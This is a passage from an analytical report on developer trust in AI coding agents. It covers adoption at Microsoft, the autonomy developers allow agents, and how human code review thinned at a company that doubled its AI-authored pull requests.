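Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks counts towards the 87%, but might have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part, and that the 2026 survey also changed its question about use and stopped asking whether respondents were professional developers. The share of people with strong concerns about agents' accuracy fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026, so trust may have risen a little. But most developers use AI even though very few trust it without conditions.

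Understanding matters for the most common condition because developers who can't follow the code will find much of it hard to verify. But in the 2025 survey, only 16% of respondents chose difficulty understanding how or why the code works as a frustration with AI tools, while 66% chose solutions that are almost right and 45% chose time-consuming debugging. Almost a quarter of respondents didn't use AI tools regularly, but even if none of them chose difficulty understanding the code, the share among regular users would be only 21%.

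This probably understates the problem, because developers who never read the code won't find it hard to understand, and some may have attributed their confusion to debugging. The finding still suggests that wrong answers put people off more than obscure ones do. Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment also preferred the agent, although those who used it understood their code less well.

### How use spreads inside a company

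Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. In part of the study, they examined who tried GitHub's Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal, and who kept using it. They could identify non-users as well as users because company records showed everyone who could have tried the tool.

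The strongest predictor of trying the agent was how many nearby colleagues already used it. When more than a quarter of the engineers who shared an engineer's manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, that engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none had. For example, this increase would turn a 2% chance of trying it in a given week into about 6%. The odds were 82% higher for engineers whose direct manager used it.

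Colleagues do similar work, so they may have found the tool useful at the same time without influencing each other. The researchers compared engineers within the same week and broad division, which only partly accounts for this. They also didn't measure how well engineers understood the agent. Many people might learn what an agent does by watching a colleague use it, in which case understanding would partly explain why use spread. Watching a colleague could also simply reassure them that using an agent is normal.

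Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent, but their odds of continuing were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who hadn't. The Copilot users may have stopped more often because they already had a tool that suited them.

The study also found that engineers who adopted Copilot CLI or Claude Code merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. That gives them a good reason to continue, even if they can't explain everything the agent does. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of Microsoft developers in which 89.1% said AI helped them a lot or quite a bit in their daily work.

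Employers also make some of the decisions about adoption. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shopify expects every employee to use AI effectively and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Microsoft announced after the study period that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences. High use is therefore weak evidence that developers are comfortable with agents, and better evidence that discomfort, including any caused by poor understanding, hasn't stopped most of them from using agents.

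### Letting agents act alone

Developers have been slower to let agents act on their own. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from changing systems without approval. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers working with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

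In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) studied why developers accept different levels of AI autonomy. They invited 8,000 Microsoft developers to describe where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and sorted the written answers into five levels of autonomy. They then related those levels to how each developer viewed the task and to the developer's traits. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the results from 448 developers, people accepted less autonomy on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome and more on demanding tasks. Developers with more AI experience or a greater tolerance for risk also accepted more.

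The result about responsibility fits the idea that understanding limits autonomy, because someone who has to answer for a change has more reason to know what is in it. The result about demanding tasks fits less well, because demanding work is often the hardest to check, and a developer worried mainly about understanding should be more reluctant to delegate it. The wish for relief may outweigh that worry. Both considerations would apply to a difficult change to a login system, and the survey doesn't show which would matter more to a particular developer.

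It is also unclear whether developers accept more autonomy as they learn what agents can do, or whether those who liked agents from the start gained the most experience. The 448 developers who took part were less than 6% of those invited, and all worked at a company that sells AI tools.

This can be consistent with Wu's finding that autonomy barely varied between activities, because an average for each activity hides individual differences. Wu's respondents also described the autonomy they already allowed, while Choudhuri's described what they would accept.

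The case that poor understanding holds back adoption is therefore stronger for autonomy than for use, especially since many of Wu's respondents wanted agents they could observe before giving them more autonomy. But autonomy can also increase without developers understanding agents any better. When Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, agents started working much longer between interruptions, and developers didn't have to learn anything new. A company could isolate the effect of understanding by giving a random half of its developers a clearer record of what their agents do, then checking whether that half allows more autonomy than the other.

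### Shipping twice as many changes

He et al. studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
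|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but AI use may not account for all of it. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for anything that affected everyone in the same month:

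log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + jump on starting to use AI + gain from accumulated use

The last two terms add up to 0.38 at the level of use in April 2026, which means 46% more pull requests (e^0.38 ≈ 1.46). The rest of the increase reached all developers at about the same time, so it could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. The 46% is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect of starting to use AI, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

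The added work doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. Reversals, in which developers undo an earlier change, rose by an estimated factor of 1.4 per developer, but pull requests rose faster, so reversals made up a slightly smaller share of them than before. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault. If this company had merged the token code from the login example, customers who had to log in again an hour early might not have complained for months.

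Review was clearly under strain. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by the end:

without human review before = 100 × (1 − 0.89) = 11

without human review by the end = 310 × (1 − 0.68) ≈ 99

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no colleague reviewed still rose ninefold. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

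People could review only so much code, as respondents in the LeadDev survey also suggested, but the company still reached its target. It used automated reviewers and, near the end, approved some changes automatically. A team's limited capacity to understand code slows shipping only while the team requires a person to review each change. He and colleagues didn't measure understanding, but developers who never open a change can't learn much from it.

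People can use AI without reducing review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely than others to have a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The review rate for other pull requests stayed at about 80%.

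The company in He's study was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending for the tools. Even there, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could have been due to chance. Older projects may be difficult for agents because much of the reasoning behind them exists only in people's heads, as Naur would have expected. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, and the study can't separate the effect of technology from that of age.

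### More coding than releases

A merged change still has to be released before customers can use it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. As an upper estimate, using the full 180%, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

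Slow human review is one possible reason that releases grow less than the amount of code when developers use agents. If agents triple the amount of code but a team releases only what someone has had time to understand, the extra code will wait. There are other possible explanations. A team that releases every two weeks may put more changes into each release. Developers may use agents for experiments they never meant to publish, or divide the same work into more pieces. Security checks and decisions about what to build also take time, and faster coding doesn't speed those up much.

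Records of where finished work waits could help distinguish these explanations. If review is the main limit, open pull requests should accumulate. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers merged a roughly constant share of pull requests, so any gap between coding and releases there would have to arise after merging. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that downloads didn't rise to match, and understanding the code better wouldn't by itself make more people want the software.

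### What a team can lose without slowing down

A team that understands little of its code may ship quickly for a year and then struggle to maintain it. The evidence on maintenance is mixed. He et al. cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al., which found that later developers could extend code written with AI as easily as other code. They also cite a study by Xu et al., in which the added output from AI left a shrinking group of experienced reviewers with more maintenance to do.

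These findings are compatible. In Borg's experiment, participants took over code that others had written, so the result suggests that AI-assisted code can be as easy for a newcomer to pick up as code written without AI. It doesn't show what a team loses when even the original developer can't explain the design. And even if each piece of code is as easy to maintain as before, twice as much code can still overwhelm the few people able to maintain it.

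Someone also has to be accountable for the software. When the application logs customers out early, they will expect the company to explain the fault and say whether their data is safe, and saying that an agent wrote the code does neither. An automated reviewer can find faults but can't take responsibility for releasing the software. Developers can be held responsible for risks they can't assess, which may be why Choudhuri's respondents wanted agents to have less autonomy in such work.

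Developers most need their own skills when the agent fails. Like Bainbridge's operators, they may then have to take over with little recent practice. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents said using AI had made them less confident in their own problem-solving. This is a reason to check whether their skills are declining too, since lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean lower skill.

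### Why understanding may come to matter less

Better models weaken several of these arguments. If an agent can find the remaining one-hour error, write a test that catches it and fix the code, developers may not need to work out how the token code handles time zones. The most common answer in the 2026 trust survey suggests that many developers want output they can easily verify, which is a less demanding standard than output they fully understand. With a good test, they can verify that a login lasts eight hours without reading the code.

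AI can also help people understand code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Using AI didn't make the review load manageable, though the researchers think heavy loads may have led people to use it in the first place. A team might reasonably leave most code unread and ask AI for an explanation only when something breaks, but this works better for learning what the code does than why it does it.

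Whether to study a change now depends on how likely someone is to need that knowledge later and how much it would help. The effort pays off when:

chance of needing the knowledge × time it would then save > time to acquire it now

Suppose a developer needs 20 minutes to understand the token code, and that knowledge would save five hours during a failure the agent can't fix. Reading the code is worthwhile if such a failure follows more than one in 15 changes like this one. If better agents and tests cut that rate to one in 100, the knowledge would have to save more than 33 hours per failure to justify the reading. Understanding a script that formats a weekly report is unlikely to save that much time. But a login system failure can lock out every customer at once, and the harm to them counts as well as the developers' time.
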